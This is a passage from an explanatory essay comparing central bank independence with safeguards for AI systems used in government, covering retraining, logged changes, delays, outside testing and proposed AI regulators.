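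In *The Myth of Independence*, political scientist Sarah Binder and investment manager Mark Spindel doubt that the Fed was ever independent in the usual sense, and call it and Congress "interdependent". Congress sets the Fed's goals, blames it when the economy does badly and threatens to change its powers, so the Fed needs political support to keep those powers. In 2015 Congress took some of the Fed's surplus capital to help pay for roads. In *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve*, Spindel (2017) doubts that this would have been so easy if the Fed had been more popular. A Law & Liberty review of *The Myth of Independence* called the myth "already long-dead", but valued the book's account of political manipulation.

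If Binder and Spindel are right, legal protection for an AI system would last only as long as legislators found it useful. They might find it very useful, because they could blame the system for unpopular decisions. A governor can defend a central bank by giving speeches and cultivating senators, but few people would want an AI system to campaign for itself.

One reply to the democratic objection is that parliament can set a system's goals in public while ministers stay out of individual decisions about how to meet them. Another reply is that it matters which elected body is in charge. The law professor Lev Menand argues, in an article summarised in The Regulatory Review's *A New Era at the Federal Reserve?*, that monetary policy belongs to Congress's power over public money, and that the US constitution was meant to keep presidents from controlling the money supply. On this view, shielding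 a system from a president is a way of obeying Congress. This reply is weaker where one party controls both the legislature and the executive, as Fidesz did in Hungary.

Unlike central banks, AI models usually come from companies, so keeping ministers away from a model may leave the company's executives in charge, and voters can't remove them.

### Protection against capture and correction

If nobody can retrain an AI system, a government can't capture it that way, but nobody can correct it either. Fixing a fault, applying a new law and favouring the government's friends can all involve the same technical process, so preventing one prevents them all. The alternative is to allow changes only for good reasons, but governments can easily claim to have them. Fernández claimed an emergency, and Erdoğan's officials said that Çetinkaya had missed his targets.

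A compulsory wait before changing an AI system can also do harm. If a faulty update made a system wrongly refuse 1 per cent of 100,000 claims a month, a 90-day wait before any correction would harm about 3,000 people. A better rule might let officials suspend a faulty version at once and return to the last approved one, while requiring a public vote and a delay for new objectives. Storing old versions makes this possible, and there is no equivalent for governors. But a government could also suspend a version because it had begun flagging contracts held by the government's friends, so any suspension should expire unless an outside body confirms it.

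Safeguards against political capture can also preserve it once it has happened. Hungary's limits on dismissing its central bank governor, for example, now protect one whom Orbán chose. An outgoing government could likewise rewrite an AI system's objectives and then lock them.

One answer is to delay any change to an AI system's objectives until after the next election. The American constitution already does this for congressional pay, which can change only after the next House election. The delay would prevent a government from using new objectives to win the coming vote, and would let a newly elected one cancel them. The drawback is that a government with a real mandate for change might wait years to carry it out. In Lohmann's model, a government may overrule its central bank but faces a penalty. A similar rule for AI systems could allow earlier changes but make them politically harder,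 for example by requiring a recorded vote and a published reason.

### Comparing the remedies

No single safeguard covers every route.

| Remedy | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Published objectives | Secret instructions and scoring weights | Training that departs from the published text, and open changes by a majority |
| Logged changes | Unrecorded edits and silent switches of model | Ordered changes with a harmless description, and doctored case files |
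| Split control | A minister or company acting alone | Agreement between the parties, or one party choosing them all |
| Delay before changes take effect | Changes timed for an election or a particular tender | Patient governments, and faults that need urgent repair |
| Outside re-testing | Retraining or a new model that shifts ordinary decisions | Behaviour that appears only in untested cases, and pressure on the testers |

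Logging works only if officials can't use secrecy rules to hide the log. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends a register of every programme that uses the most advanced AI systems, including those in defence and intelligence. Officials could classify an entry's content but not its existence. The paper also favours several partly independent centres of control that watch one another, each with its own means of intervening.

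Dividing control of an institution can fail if power over one part gives leverage over the other. Former Fed governor Tarullo (2025) calls it unworkable for Trump to supervise the Fed's banking regulation but not its monetary policy, because a president who can dismiss governors over regulation can use that threat to influence interest rates. An AI system's objectives would be just as exposed to a minister who couldn't change them directly but could cancel the supplier's other contracts.

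Testing has to continue after a model is approved. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which is about policing, notes that approval of one version of a model is no evidence about the next. It proposes a body that can demand new tests and suspend a system. This body must be independent of the government as well as of suppliers and the police, the paper argues, because ministers have staked their reputations on AI saving money.

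Governments can also put pressure on the testers. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and its work moved towards crime and national security. A government may legitimately change what its own institute studies, but it could use the same power to stop a test it disliked. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) therefore recommends oversight bodies that can compel the disclosure of evidence. It also proposes that an AI system's decision-making authority expire on a fixed date. Expiry forces a public review, but it also gives every government a regular chance to demand something in return for renewal.

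### Copying the Fed

The idea of a central bank for AI goes back at least to June 2023, when Marketplace ran *What if we had something like the Federal Reserve for AI?* The proposal that now copies the Fed's structure most closely is *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*. It proposes a Federal AI Safety Commission whose seven members would serve fourteen-year terms and would not depend on Congress for money.

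American law probably no longer allows Congress to protect the leaders of an AI regulator from dismissal. On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the leaders of most independent agencies at will. *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026) calls for a multimember body that can investigate and fine companies. Sunstein would prefer it to be independent but thinks Congress probably lacks the power to make it so. He suggests that the president could publicly promise not to dismiss members without cause, although no court could enforce the promise. If the courts forbid protection from dismissal, *A Federal AI Authority*, by Jason Poulos, a candidate for Congress in Massachusetts, would rely on dedicated funding, staggered terms, binding standards and a parallel tier of state regulators. The state regulators may be the strongest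 part of this plan, because a president can't dismiss them.

Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, draws the opposite conclusion and would avoid a federal agency. He proposes a private board to write standards and independent auditors to check compliance, as in accounting. The international accounting board cut its ties to the industry in 2001. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has overseen it, and the group's only power over the board is a veto over who sits on it. Judging by Hungary, that is a lot of power, but it is safer here because regulators from several jurisdictions share it.

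Other proposals borrow from the supervision of banks and brokers. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) adapts Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis, so that safety requirements tighten when AI capabilities advance quickly. According to Lawfare, Google and Treasury Secretary Bessent have backed AI versions of FINRA, the federally supervised, industry-funded body that oversees American brokers.

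Critics doubt that the FINRA model would work well for AI. Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, objects to copying it wholesale. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, would give industry bodies only a narrow role beneath public oversight.

Most of these plans are meant to protect the public from AI companies. They would do much less to stop a government from changing the decisions of its own benefits or procurement system, and some would give that government another body to control.

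A regulator can also lose its independence before it opens. Poland's digital ministry planned a fully independent AI agency, but the finance ministry objected to the cost. According to the think tank interface, the compromise keeps a separate commission but makes it depend on the digital ministry for operational support.
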